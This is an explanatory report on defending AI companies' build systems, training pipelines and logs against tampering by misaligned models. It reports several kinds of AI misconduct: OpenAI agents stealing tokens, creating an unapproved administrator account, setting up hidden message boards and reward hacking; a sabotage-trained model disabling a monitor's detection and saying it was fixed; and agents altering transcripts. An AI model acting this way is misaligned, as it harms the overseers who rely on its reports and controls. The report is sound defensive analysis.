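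An old version of a program can also pass these checks. If version 4.1 has a known security flaw, an intruder who controls the store could offer it in place of 4.2, because its signature and provenance are still genuine. Pinning prevents this, but a consumer that accepts any properly signed version needs to set a minimum version.

A compromised builder can produce an altered program and sign provenance that names the correct source. The consumer cannot detect the change from the signed record. Build L3 makes it hard for one build job to tamper with another in this way, but it does not cover someone who controls the build service. Rebuilding the program on a separate system and comparing the results can reveal the change.

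An intruder with a stolen signing key can sign artifacts without using the real builder. The consumer accepts them because the signatures are valid and come from a trusted key, much as OpenAI's package store accepted login tokens that agents had made with its stolen key. Requiring a log entry for each signature gives the company a chance to notice signatures that match none of its builds. A signed timestamp from a separate service also lets the company stop trusting everything signed after the theft while keeping the software it signed before.

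## Rebuilding software independently to find tampering

Signatures and provenance cannot reveal tampering by an intruder who controls the builder. To find it, someone has to rebuild the software from the same source on a machine the intruder does not control and compare the two results.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, which large companies and US government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2020 the company sent customers updates that contained a backdoor. The attackers had broken into the environment that built Orion. They had not changed the source repository, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program they left in the build environment that replaced one source file during each build and restored the original afterwards, so an engineer who read the code before or after a build would have seen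 nothing wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about January 2019 | Attackers had access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release |
| February 20, 2020 | They began inserting the backdoor |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds released the altered versions |
| June 2020 | The attackers removed their code from the build environment |
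| December 12, 2020 | The security company FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor |

SolarWinds first dated the break-in to September 4, 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021), but later found signs of access from at least eight months earlier. It never established exactly how or when the attackers got in.

FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a theft of its own security tools, almost ten months after the attackers began inserting it. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, though SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The discovery therefore depended on the attackers using the backdoor. A backdoor that a misaligned model left for a later model might go unused for a long time, leaving no attack to investigate.

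In the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021), open-source security specialist David A. Wheeler explained why the usual advice failed. Installing only signed software did not help because SolarWinds had signed the compromised versions, and installing updates promptly made things worse. Wheeler recommended better security for build systems but doubted that this would necessarily have stopped the attack. The only strong countermeasure he knew of was for independent organisations to build the source themselves and check that they got the same program.

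Rebuilding the software independently would probably have exposed the tampering in Orion, since the repository still held the genuine code. But this method requires a build that gives the same output every time, and Wheeler noted that almost no software had such a build.

### Getting the same file twice

*Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition of a reproducible build: anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy of the artifact. Ordinary builds often fail this test for mundane reasons. For example, if a tool writes the time into a program, two builds made a minute apart will have different digests even though they behave identically.

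Levsen, who has worked on the problem for Debian since 2014, lists timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by build paths. Debian is a Linux distribution, meaning an operating system assembled from thousands of separately written packages. The main causes and their usual remedies are these:

| What varies | How it gets into the artifact | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tools record when the build ran | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
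| Build path | The program includes the name of the folder that held its source | Use the same folder name everywhere, or leave it out |
| Time zone and language | Dates and sorted lists come out differently | Fix both settings |
| File order | Computers list the same files in different orders | Sort the files before packing them |
| Random numbers and parallel work | Parts of the build finish in a different order | Fix the random seed and the order of writing |
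| Tools and packages | Another compiler version produces different machine code | Record and reuse the exact versions |

Engineers can look for these problems by deliberately changing the build conditions. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps software distributions with this work, maintains a tool that shuffles the order of files to expose builds that depend on that order.

Comparing the results is much easier than making them match. Each builder computes a digest of its output and signs it, and anyone can check whether the digests agree. NixOS, another Linux distribution, has a server that collects separately signed digests from different builders, according to Reproducible Builds (2025). If two digests differ, the program diffoscope unpacks the files and shows where they differ. An engineer then has to decide whether the difference comes from something harmless, such as an old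 timestamp, or from possible tampering.

Debian's rebuilding service does this on a large scale. When Debian first builds a package, it records the versions of the tools and packages it used. The service fetches the same versions, builds the package again and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes. Levsen wants other people to run copies of the service so that users don't have to trust Levsen alone.

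### How far software distributions have got

By May 2026, the service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary Intel and AMD computers in Debian's next release, forky, and 95.6% in the current release, trixie. The rate for trixie's security updates was lower, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages were responsible for the failures. The lower rate matters because users install security updates quickly and with little scrutiny.

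Debian now stops packages from entering the next release if they are new and not reproducible, or if they used to be reproducible and no longer are. It grants exceptions on request and has not yet started removing older packages that are not reproducible. Levsen calls reaching 100% a political decision rather than a technical one. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Fedora, another major distribution, set a goal of 99% but postponed it to version 44.

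Python packages matter more to AI companies, since most AI research code is written in Python, but they are much further behind on reproducibility. In *No Snake Oil*, which Reproducible Builds summarised in July, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from the main public store of Python packages, using two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files.

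The researchers also wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. It matched 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds from equivalent source and 78.9% of the other's. This is a large improvement, but users then have to trust the program to classify differences correctly. A short comparison can confirm that two files are identical, but no program can decide in every case whether two different files behave the same way.

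These rates determine whether a mismatch is useful evidence of tampering. A company that rebuilt 1,000 untampered packages at Debian's 97.2% rate would have 28 mismatches to explain. At the better Python rate it would have 809, and an altered package could easily go unnoticed among them. An AI company therefore needs to fix the causes of ordinary build variation before it can use rebuilding to detect tampering.

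Reproducibility also decays over time. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, had confirmed 18,904 app versions as reproducible between 2018 and 2026. When Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild them, 83% still built, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% remained reproducible. The usual reason for a failed build was a package that no longer existed. A company that may need to investigate a two-year-old program should therefore keep everything that went into it in storage that its models cannot change.

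### When the published source is different

A rebuild from compromised source code will also be compromised. In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes how he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. On an affected machine, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

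Open-source projects often publish each release as an archive, separately from the repository where they develop the code. One part of the xz backdoor was only in the release archives. The rest was in the repository, disguised as test data, and couldn't get into the finished program without the part in the archives. Larhzu (2024), the project's original maintainer, wrote that another developer, known as Jia Tan, had created and signed the archives. The signatures were genuine, as they had been in the SolarWinds attack.

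Two honest builders who started from the xz archive could have produced identical programs, both with the backdoor. To detect it, they would also have needed to compare the archive with the repository. This comparison can be difficult because release archives often contain harmless files that the repository lacks, and it is sometimes unclear which version in the repository an archive came from.

*VCAligner*, another paper that Reproducible Builds summarised, measured this for 2,984 popular Python packages. Following version labels worked for about 85% of them. Auditors checking the rest by hand would have had to examine more than 10.3 million recorded changes. Matching file contents to repository history reduced this to under 65,000.

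An AI company can avoid most of this trouble for its own software by building directly from an approved version in its repository, but it still has to compare source archives for the outside packages it uses. If the repository itself contains harmful code, for example because a coding agent's bad change passed review, every untampered rebuild will include it.

### Thompson's compiler

Clean source code and matching builds don't rule out tampering in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how tampering could survive in a compiler without appearing in its source code.

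*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a compiler altered to recognise the Unix login program. Whenever it compiles that program, it adds a secret password that works for any account. The change is visible in the compiler's source but not in the login program's.

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, and build each new version with the previous one. Thompson's second change exploits this by making the altered compiler recognise its own source code too, and insert both changes into the new compiler. After one such build, the attacker can delete the changes from the source. Every later version will still have them, because the version that builds it inserts them again.

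Rebuilding does not expose an altered compiler if both builders use descendants of it. They will get the same compromised program and take the match as a sign that it is safe. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code could protect people from using untrusted code.

Thompson tried the idea on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* corrects an earlier belief that the group never noticed. A mistake by Thompson made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group found this odd and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, perhaps without ever understanding what they had found. Criminals have since used simpler forms of the idea. In 2009 a virus infected compilers for the Delphi language, which then infected the programs they built.

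Thompson's argument implies that a model inside an AI company could alter a build tool once, and the tampering could persist without any further action by the model.

### Diverse double-compiling

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) shows how to check a suspect compiler with a different one. Wheeler credits the original idea to a short 1998 posting by Henry Spencer, and adds a formal proof and experiments.

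Take a compiler program *A*, which the company wants to check, and the source code *s* from which it supposedly came. The company also has an unrelated compiler, *T*. If *c(s, X)* means the result of compiling *s* with compiler *X*, the check is

*B₁ = c(s, T)*

*B₂ = c(s, B₁)*

*Is B₂ identical to A?*

The unrelated compiler *T* translates the source into a working compiler, *B₁*. Its bytes will almost certainly differ from those of *A*, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine code. But *A* and *B₁* are supposed to be the same program, so they should do the same thing. Wheeler compares this to using two different compilers on a program that prints the answer to 2 + 2. The compiled programs contain different machine code, but both print 4.

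When *B₁* compiles *s*, the result, *B₂*, should be exactly what *A* produces from *s*. An untampered *A* that built itself from *s* produces another copy of *A*, so *B₂* should match *A*. If *A* contains hidden changes that are not in *s*, this process cannot copy them into *B₂*, because *A* was not used to make it, and the two files will differ.

This version covers a compiler that built itself. If an older "parent" compiler built *A*, the company first compiles the parent's source with *T*, then uses the resulting compiler to compile *s*.

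The proof depends on several assumptions. *T* must be free of hidden code that would affect this particular check, though it can be slow, lack features or even be malicious in some unrelated way. The same goes for the computers involved, the program that compares the files and the means of obtaining the source. *T* must also interpret the language as the source requires, and the compiler under test must always produce the same output from the same input.

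A match proves only that *A* corresponds to its source, so people still have to review the source for harmful code. A mismatch can have causes other than an attack. Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build with the original tools, because many organisations have not kept enough information to do this. If the repeat fails, the company needs to fix its record-keeping before it can learn anything from *T*.

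Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler with deliberate tampering, which the check exposed. These experiments are good evidence that the method is practical, although its main advocate ran them. Developers later used it on GNU Mes, a small compiler intended as a trustworthy starting point for building a whole operating system. Three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC all produced the same file. Wheeler welcomed this result but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems had so much in common.

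### Two builders and one model

A second build, like a second code review, is less useful for finding tampering the more the two builders share. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two builders has a 1% chance of being compromised. If they are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If a single model runs both, and its misalignment is what would compromise them, the chance that the second is compromised when the first is can rise to 100%. The chance that both are compromised would then be 1%.

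| If the first builder is compromised, chance that the second is too | Chance that both are |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 100% (one cause for both) | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

The last row is the worst case, since both events together can't be more likely than either alone. The second builder adds no protection in that case, and adding more builders wouldn't help. Five builders run by the same model could still all be compromised 1% of the time, compared with about once in ten billion cases if they were independent.

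The real difference may be larger than the table shows, because two compromised builders can fool a comparison only if they produce the same altered file. Two unrelated intruders would be very unlikely to do this by accident, but copies of one model could agree on a change through a shared store or write the same one independently.

Programs written by different people do not necessarily fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than independent errors would explain, perhaps because some parts of the specification were hard for everybody. Wheeler argues that this does not undermine diverse double-compiling, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to end up with the same elaborate self-copying tampering by mistake.

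That answer is convincing for accidents, but for deliberate tampering, Wheeler relies on having good reason to trust *T*. A company loses that reason if the same model maintains both its main compiler and *T*. Wheeler's proof would still be correct, but one of its assumptions might be false.

### Keeping the second builder independent

After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so an attacker who steals one set of credentials can no longer alter all three builds. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* adds that the company now creates build machines for each task and destroys them afterwards, so an intruder has no lasting machine to stay on.

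An AI company needs more than this separation, because three environments with different passwords are still closely related if one coding agent writes the build scripts for all of them. The second builder should be maintained without help from the model that maintains the first. A small team of engineers could do this, or a model from a different family whose work people review. The main model should have no write access to the second builder, its tools or its stored packages. The two builders should also use different CI tokens, since OpenAI's agents stole such tokens in July 2026.

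The comparison needs even stricter protection than the builders, because a model that can edit the comparing program, or the rule that decides what happens after a mismatch, doesn't need to compromise a second builder. The program can be very short, so people can write it themselves, read all of it and run it on a machine that does nothing else.

An old compiler is an easy source of independence, because a model trained in 2026 could not have tampered with a compiler released in 2015, provided that the company's copy still matches a digest published at the time. The old compiler may be too slow for daily work or too old to understand the latest code, but it may only need to compile an early compiler in a series where each one compiles the next. Wheeler also points out that the defender can choose *T* after an attack has happened, or keep it secret, but this advantage disappears if the choice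 is written in a repository that the model reads.

Outside checks are harder when the code is secret. Anyone can rebuild Debian because its source is public, but few AI companies would publish the software that trains and monitors their models. Wheeler suggests that a few trusted outside organisations could rebuild closed-source software under agreement, much as auditors see a company's private accounts. This seems worthwhile for monitoring software, where a shared mistake would harm a company most. Model checkpoints would still need other defences, since repeating a large training run costs too much.

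Building everything twice would roughly double the computing needed for builds, and engineers would have to investigate every difference. A company can reasonably start with the compiler, the build service, the sandboxes and the monitoring programs, and rebuild those at each release instead of after every code change. It can test this process by making a harmless change to one builder's output and seeing whether anyone stops the release.

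## Protecting the training of successor models

Rebuilding a training program shows whether it matches its source code, but provides little evidence about the model it trains. That model also depends on data, scores and earlier weights, any of which a misaligned predecessor may have helped to produce.

### What one model makes for the next

Anthropic uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor agents on its infrastructure and help assess whether new models are aligned, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Delaney and colleagues give a longer list of things a model could corrupt, including the environments a successor trains in and the graders that score it. A training environment is a task and the simulated setting where the model attempts it. A grader is a program, often another model,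 that rates the attempt.

To trace a harmful change to its author, a company needs a different record for each of these:

| What an earlier model may help to make | How a change could affect the successor | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It learns from planted examples | The model, run and instructions behind each sample, and every later edit |
| Training environments | It practises behaviour nobody intended | The author of each task, and the shared services a run could reach |
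| Training code | Its weights change in a way nobody approved | The author and approvers of each change, and the digest of the program that ran |
| Graders | Bad attempts earn good scores | The digest of the grader and its instructions, kept with every score |
| Test results | It looks safer than it is | The digest of the checkpoint, the version of the test and the full transcripts |
| Checkpoints | Somebody replaces its weights | The digest, the signer, and the code, data and earlier checkpoint behind it |

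These records should identify the model and run that produced each sample as well as the login, because fifty agents might publish data through one machine account. The software around the model should record this information, since a misaligned model could misreport its own work.

Suppose a company finds in June that a model it has used since March is misaligned. If it recorded which data, code and scores came from that model, and which checkpoints depended on them, it can identify every affected checkpoint. Otherwise, it has to suspect everyone's work from those three months.

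### Signed checkpoints and dataset digests

Once a dataset has passed review, the company can record a single digest that covers all its files. Before training begins, the job recomputes the digest and exits if the result differs from the approved one.

Checkpoints need similar protection. In *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry that somebody could train a harmful model separately and replace the real weights with its weights. They think the most promising defence is to sign checkpoints and verify their origin at each stage of development. Serving systems should also regularly compare the weights they are running with the approved digest. This is much harder during training because the weights change with every update, so there is no fixed digest.

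One answer is a ledger that the training job adds to as it goes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one in which each entry holds the step number, the documents used, some test results and a digest of the current weights. Each new digest also covers the one before it:

*h₀ = digest of the starting weights*

*hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ followed by entry t)*

Changing entry 500 in the ledger would change its digest and every later digest. An auditor checks that the documents match the approved dataset and that the chain of digests ends at the recorded final digest. The auditor also compares the first and last entries with the known starting weights and the finished model, and looks for test results that don't fit the rest of the ledger.

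A training job that wrote false entries to the ledger from the start would still produce a valid chain. A valid chain shows only that nobody rewrote the entries afterwards. To check that training on the listed documents turned one set of weights into the next, somebody has to repeat the computation.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that keeping everything needed to repeat every step would take an enormous amount of storage. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights after each of 100,000 updates would take 200 petabytes. The digests for those updates would fit in 3.2 megabytes. A reasonable compromise is to record a digest at every update and save the weights at every thousandth, which reduces the storage to about 200 terabytes.

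### Why exact repetition is hard

Hatta (2026) writes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that a model's final weights depend on the random numbers drawn during training, the exact software versions and the hardware, as well as the code, data and settings. Even a developer who disclosed all the usual materials could not guarantee that someone else would get identical weights.

Much of the difficulty comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

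AI chips add many numbers in parallel, often in whatever order the parts finish. *DASH* (2026) measured how this affects gradients, the corrections that training computes for the weights. Gradients differed between runs by around 0.0001 with ordinary software and matched exactly with software that fixed the order. A small difference early on affects every later update, and a difference in one bit changes a checkpoint's digest. A digest mismatch between two ordinary training runs is therefore not evidence of tampering.

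Fixing the order can slow training down. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, for one such rewrite. The Chinese company DeepSeek now fixes the order for a large model and says the slowdown is minimal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company wrote its own routines for the calculations where order varied, and that its matrix multiplication was at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

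DeepSeek did this mainly to make training easier to debug, but it would also help a defender. A company whose training is fully deterministic can rerun a short stretch between two saved checkpoints on the same kind of hardware and expect the same digest.

### Checking part of a training run

Repeating an entire large training run costs too much, so partial checks repeat only a sample of it. In an early method called proof-of-learning, the trainer saved checkpoints and a list of the data used between them so that a verifier could rerun some of the intervals. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts that later researchers showed a dishonest trainer could produce records that passed this check for less than honest training costs.

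*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check for post-training, the later stages that adapt a model to particular uses. The trainer commits to its results by publishing their digests. The verifier then chooses parts at random, reruns them and compares the gradients, rejecting any difference outside the range seen between honest runs on different chips. None of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded, including one designed to defeat this particular check, and the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest training. It added 14.3% to the computation required.

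The scheme was designed for customers who pay another company to train a model. Part of its protection comes from a deposit that a dishonest trainer would lose, and that loss wouldn't deter a misaligned model. The scheme also covers only changes large enough to show up in the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that training keeps alongside the weights.

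*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays about 1% of the updates. In tests, the method took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. It detected added, removed or substituted data almost every time when the change was large enough to poison a model. At a 1% replay rate, the chance of replaying at least one altered update is about 63% if 100 updates were altered and over 99% if 500 were. Replaying 5% raises the chance for 100 altered updates to over 99%, so a company should choose the rate based on the smallest number of altered updates it needs to catch.

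The largest model tested had about 2 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the biggest models have. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate the program that writes the record, although both run on the same computer. As with a build service, a company should have its most capable models attack the recording program before relying on it.

Even a perfect replay confirms only that the company trained the model as it declared. If the approved data contains planted examples or a grader rewards cheating, the replay will repeat the flaw because it uses the same data and grader.

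### What OpenAI's models learned in training

OpenAI found this second problem in its own training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make whatever it did in its best-scoring attempts more likely, whether skilful or dishonest.

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past attempts, using automated monitors to read the models' reasoning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website didn't allow this. The agent explored its environment until it could take control of the machine and change the time directly, and it received a reward for this too.

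OpenAI calls this out-of-bounds probing. It became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July activity. Agents were especially likely to do it when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken.

Some agents also learned to communicate without permission. In rare cases, they found ways to work together when the approved tool for this was switched off. The total rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during training, so a company that tracked only the total would have missed a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share.

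These findings come from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research (2026) left the training incidents out of their investigation, and OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight to find this kind of behaviour. The rise in probing during training is consistent with rewards teaching the models to probe, but the models may also have probed more because they were getting better at it. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what happened in July. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked that outside investigators be able to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it, which would require much of the record-keeping in the table above.

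### How a habit survives after the store is wiped

Suppose an agent stuck on a training task searches a shared store and finds a note from another agent with the information it needs. It then finishes the task and gets a high score. The next update makes all the steps it took slightly more likely, including the search for notes. If this happens often enough, the model learns to look for such notes. Deleting every note in the store would not remove this habit, because it is in the weights that each new run starts with.

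This may have happened at OpenAI. Its research model trained while the first message board existed, and started a second board after the company erased the first. OpenAI believes that training probably made the idea more obvious to the agents.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Agents came up with the first board in May without an earlier one to learn from, so they could have done it again without having learned a habit. The second board also worked differently, so the agents did not simply repeat a memorised technique. A good test would be to give an empty store to two checkpoints of the model, one from before it had access to any message board and one from after, and compare how often each tries to leave messages.

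A company that finds such a board should still treat every model trained with access to the store as possibly affected. OpenAI had started training several research models in May and June. Mowshowitz, writing before the full technical report came out, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had returned other exposed models to earlier checkpoints. He added that Anthropic once rewound the training of a Mythos model after an alignment mistake, so rewinding is at least practical. But a company can only rewind a model if it has kept a clean checkpoint and knows which runs could reach the store and when.

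OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for responding to problematic behaviour during reinforcement learning. Depending on how serious the behaviour is, the company would contain it immediately, correct it during the run or deal with it before the next one. It is also strengthening its filters for model-written data and extending its alignment tests to models used only internally, including those whose outputs help train others.

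Acting on these alarms might teach models to get better at fooling the monitor. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this concern when he asked what would happen if OpenAI stopped a misbehaving attempt and carried on training without it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed working out but that the company was being careful about this. Until there is a better answer, it seems safer to use the alarms to find and repair the tasks that reward bad behaviour than to train the model on the alarms.

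### Auditing models trained to sabotage

If bad data or rewards get through, the company may still find the problem by testing the finished model. Treutlein and colleagues tested how well Anthropic's audit would do this. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two versions that had no such training.

To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage tasks taken from real work inside Anthropic. They then removed the instructions and the model's private planning, and trained the saboteurs on what was left. Two saboteurs learned from examples of subtle sabotage and the third from examples of blatant damage. One of the first two also trained on invented documents that gave Claude a motive. The researchers did not train any of the three to hide from an audit.

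An AI agent acting as auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as Anthropic's pre-release audits. Sam Bowman, a researcher who co-wrote the study and does similar work in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without being told which models they were.

| | Human with automated auditor | Automated auditor alone |
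|---|---|---|
| Saboteur trained on blatant damage | Caught | Caught |
| Two saboteurs trained on subtle sabotage | Both caught | Both missed |
| Two harmless models | Neither judged a likely saboteur | Scores similar to the subtle saboteurs |

Bowman was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was one, and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one. Five models is a small sample, but luck doesn't explain the result, because the transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage. In one, a model had to repair a crashing service that monitored AI outputs. It removed the service's ability to detect misbehaviour and said the problem was fixed.

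The automated auditor had usually noticed such examples in individual conversations but lost them when it combined thousands of results into averages and a summary. Bowman caught the subtle saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company can easily do the same, and should, even when a new model's average scores look fine.

The harmless models made the test harder because they misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released models. All three saboteurs would have stood out on scores alone if compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. The test was too easy in another respect, because the saboteurs also did damage in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. But the two subtle saboteurs did something blatant in fewer than 1% of their responses to ordinary users' coding tasks, and the audit still found them.

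The result is much less reassuring for a model that hides its aims. Such a model might behave well whenever it suspected a test, or sabotage only when it was certain the work was real. It might also do slightly worse work that looked like honest mistakes. An auditor would then have to compare its performance over many tasks instead of looking for one damning conversation, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this well. Some of the confessions in the study may also have depended on how the researchers made the saboteurs, so a model that became misaligned in another way might not confess.

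The study is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that openly sabotaged its work. It offers little evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a hidden aim that a model had deliberately given its successor, which is the case the records and training checks have to cover.

### Defences for data and weights

Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the attackers a company should prepare for, alongside governments, dishonest insiders and terrorists. They thought current models probably couldn't corrupt a successor but might soon be able to. They recommend securing the infrastructure, auditing both the data and the model, and limiting what the model can do once it is deployed, because they don't expect any one of these measures to be enough.

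Filters alone are a weak defence for training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. At about 1,150 tokens (words or parts of words) each, those documents total about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removed 99.9% of the harmful text, an attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That would still be about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

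The calculation assumes that the same small number would work for a much larger model. Giving a model a lasting aim might also be much harder than planting a simple trigger, and 287 million tokens is a lot of text for a single agent to write unnoticed. But a model whose job is to generate training data may write that much as part of its normal work. On this point, Anthropic seems justified in having lowered its grade for data monitoring to "weak" in April.

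Some harmful data may not look harmful. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's trait by training on text the other model wrote, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. This works only if both models come from the same base model, as successive versions of a company's model may. Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect it in the data. They consider it critical to record which model wrote each sample, so that a company can be especially careful with text from models closely related to the one it is training. If a model later turns out to be misaligned, the company can also use the record to remove everything that model wrote, without having to recognise what is wrong with the text.

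The recommended storage for approved datasets accepts each file once and never lets anyone change it. The company should keep copies in separate places, recompute the files' digests regularly and log every filter or edit. Several people should have to approve any change to a dataset or release of a model. Copies of the model that wrote the data would be poor substitutes for those people, for the same reason they make poor code reviewers.

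The filters need protection too, because a model that can weaken a filter doesn't have to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples the filter should catch and investigating if any get through. They also suggest dividing the work so that few people know how all the filters operate. This makes the filters harder to evade, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that it slows the work and leaves a lot of power with the few who do know.

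Many of these measures would slow researchers down, and Banerjee and Aarne expect companies to resist them for that reason. Recording the source of each sample is one of the easier ones, because the software that requests the text already specifies which model to call. It is also one of the most urgent, since a company that mixes the outputs of several models without labels may never be able to separate them.

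## Detecting misuse of build systems

Records of which model wrote what help a company clean up after it learns that a model is misaligned. To learn this sooner, the company needs someone to read records of current activity on its build machines and artifact stores. OpenAI had some of these records in the summer of 2026, and its monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. But after agents created an administrator account in the package store, almost nine days passed before anyone found it.

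### The records a defender needs

Suppose a new version of a package appears in the release area of a company's artifact store. The store's log shows that the build system's account uploaded it, which is normal. To check whether the upload was genuine, an investigator looks for a build job that finished at about the same time and produced a file with the same digest. If there is no such job, somebody used the build system's account without running a build. The identity log then shows which machine received the login, the network log shows what else that machine contacted, and the host log shows which program sent the file.

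| Record | What it should contain | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each login, the run or person it belongs to, and every change of permissions | An account with administrator rights that nobody approved |
| Store access | Every read, write, deletion and change of settings, with the digest of each file | One run reading what another run left |
| Build | The source version, inputs, instructions and output digest of each job | A published file that no build produced |
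| Network | Connections that succeeded or failed, and how much data they carried | A store contacting an address outside the company |
| Host | Programs that started, files they opened and privileges they gained | A build job running something that its instructions don't include |

An investigator can connect these records only if they use the same label for a run and their timestamps come from synchronized clocks. The records also have to go back far enough. The first file that OpenAI knows an agent left in its store dates from 91 days before the July 20 investigation, so a company that kept its store logs for only 30 days would have lost the first two months of evidence.

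OpenAI's August plan covers most of the items in the table. In it, the company promises the same basic monitoring in every research environment, including logins, permissions, network traffic and changes to cloud infrastructure, with extra sensors on individual machines. The plan doesn't list build logs separately, but it should, because agents stole tokens for the company's CI platform in July.

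### Who must not be able to change the records

The models being monitored should not be able to edit or delete the artifact store's logs. Neither should the store's administrators, because a model may gain administrator access. The store should send each log entry immediately to a separate service that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. People other than the store's administrators should run that service, using accounts that have no access to the store. If a machine's entries stop arriving, that should trigger an alert.

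The monitoring tools need the same protection. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI describes no attempt to use them against the tool, but a company should keep such credentials where the systems it monitors can't reach them.

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat a model's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, meaning data that an attacker may have written. The systems that record and display this material then become security-critical infrastructure. Investigators usually read a transcript through a viewing program, and an error in that program could mislead them even if the stored record is correct. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, which gives companies some time to make these changes.

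Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers reviewed, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. A company can look for such alterations by comparing a transcript with records made outside the sandbox.

### Reading the model's reasoning alongside the logs

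A log shows what an agent did but often not why. An agent that requests twenty packages it doesn't need during a test run may be exploring the store, or may just be confused. A sentence of the agent's written reasoning can often show which. But an agent may write about doing something and never try it, so a reviewer needs both the log and the reasoning.

No company has enough people to read everything its agents write. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the outside investigators at OpenAI were allowed to process 40 million tokens a minute at the start and 400 million by the end.

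OpenAI reviews its agents in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The later stages use more computing power per case, which is practical because the earlier ones have dismissed most of the activity.

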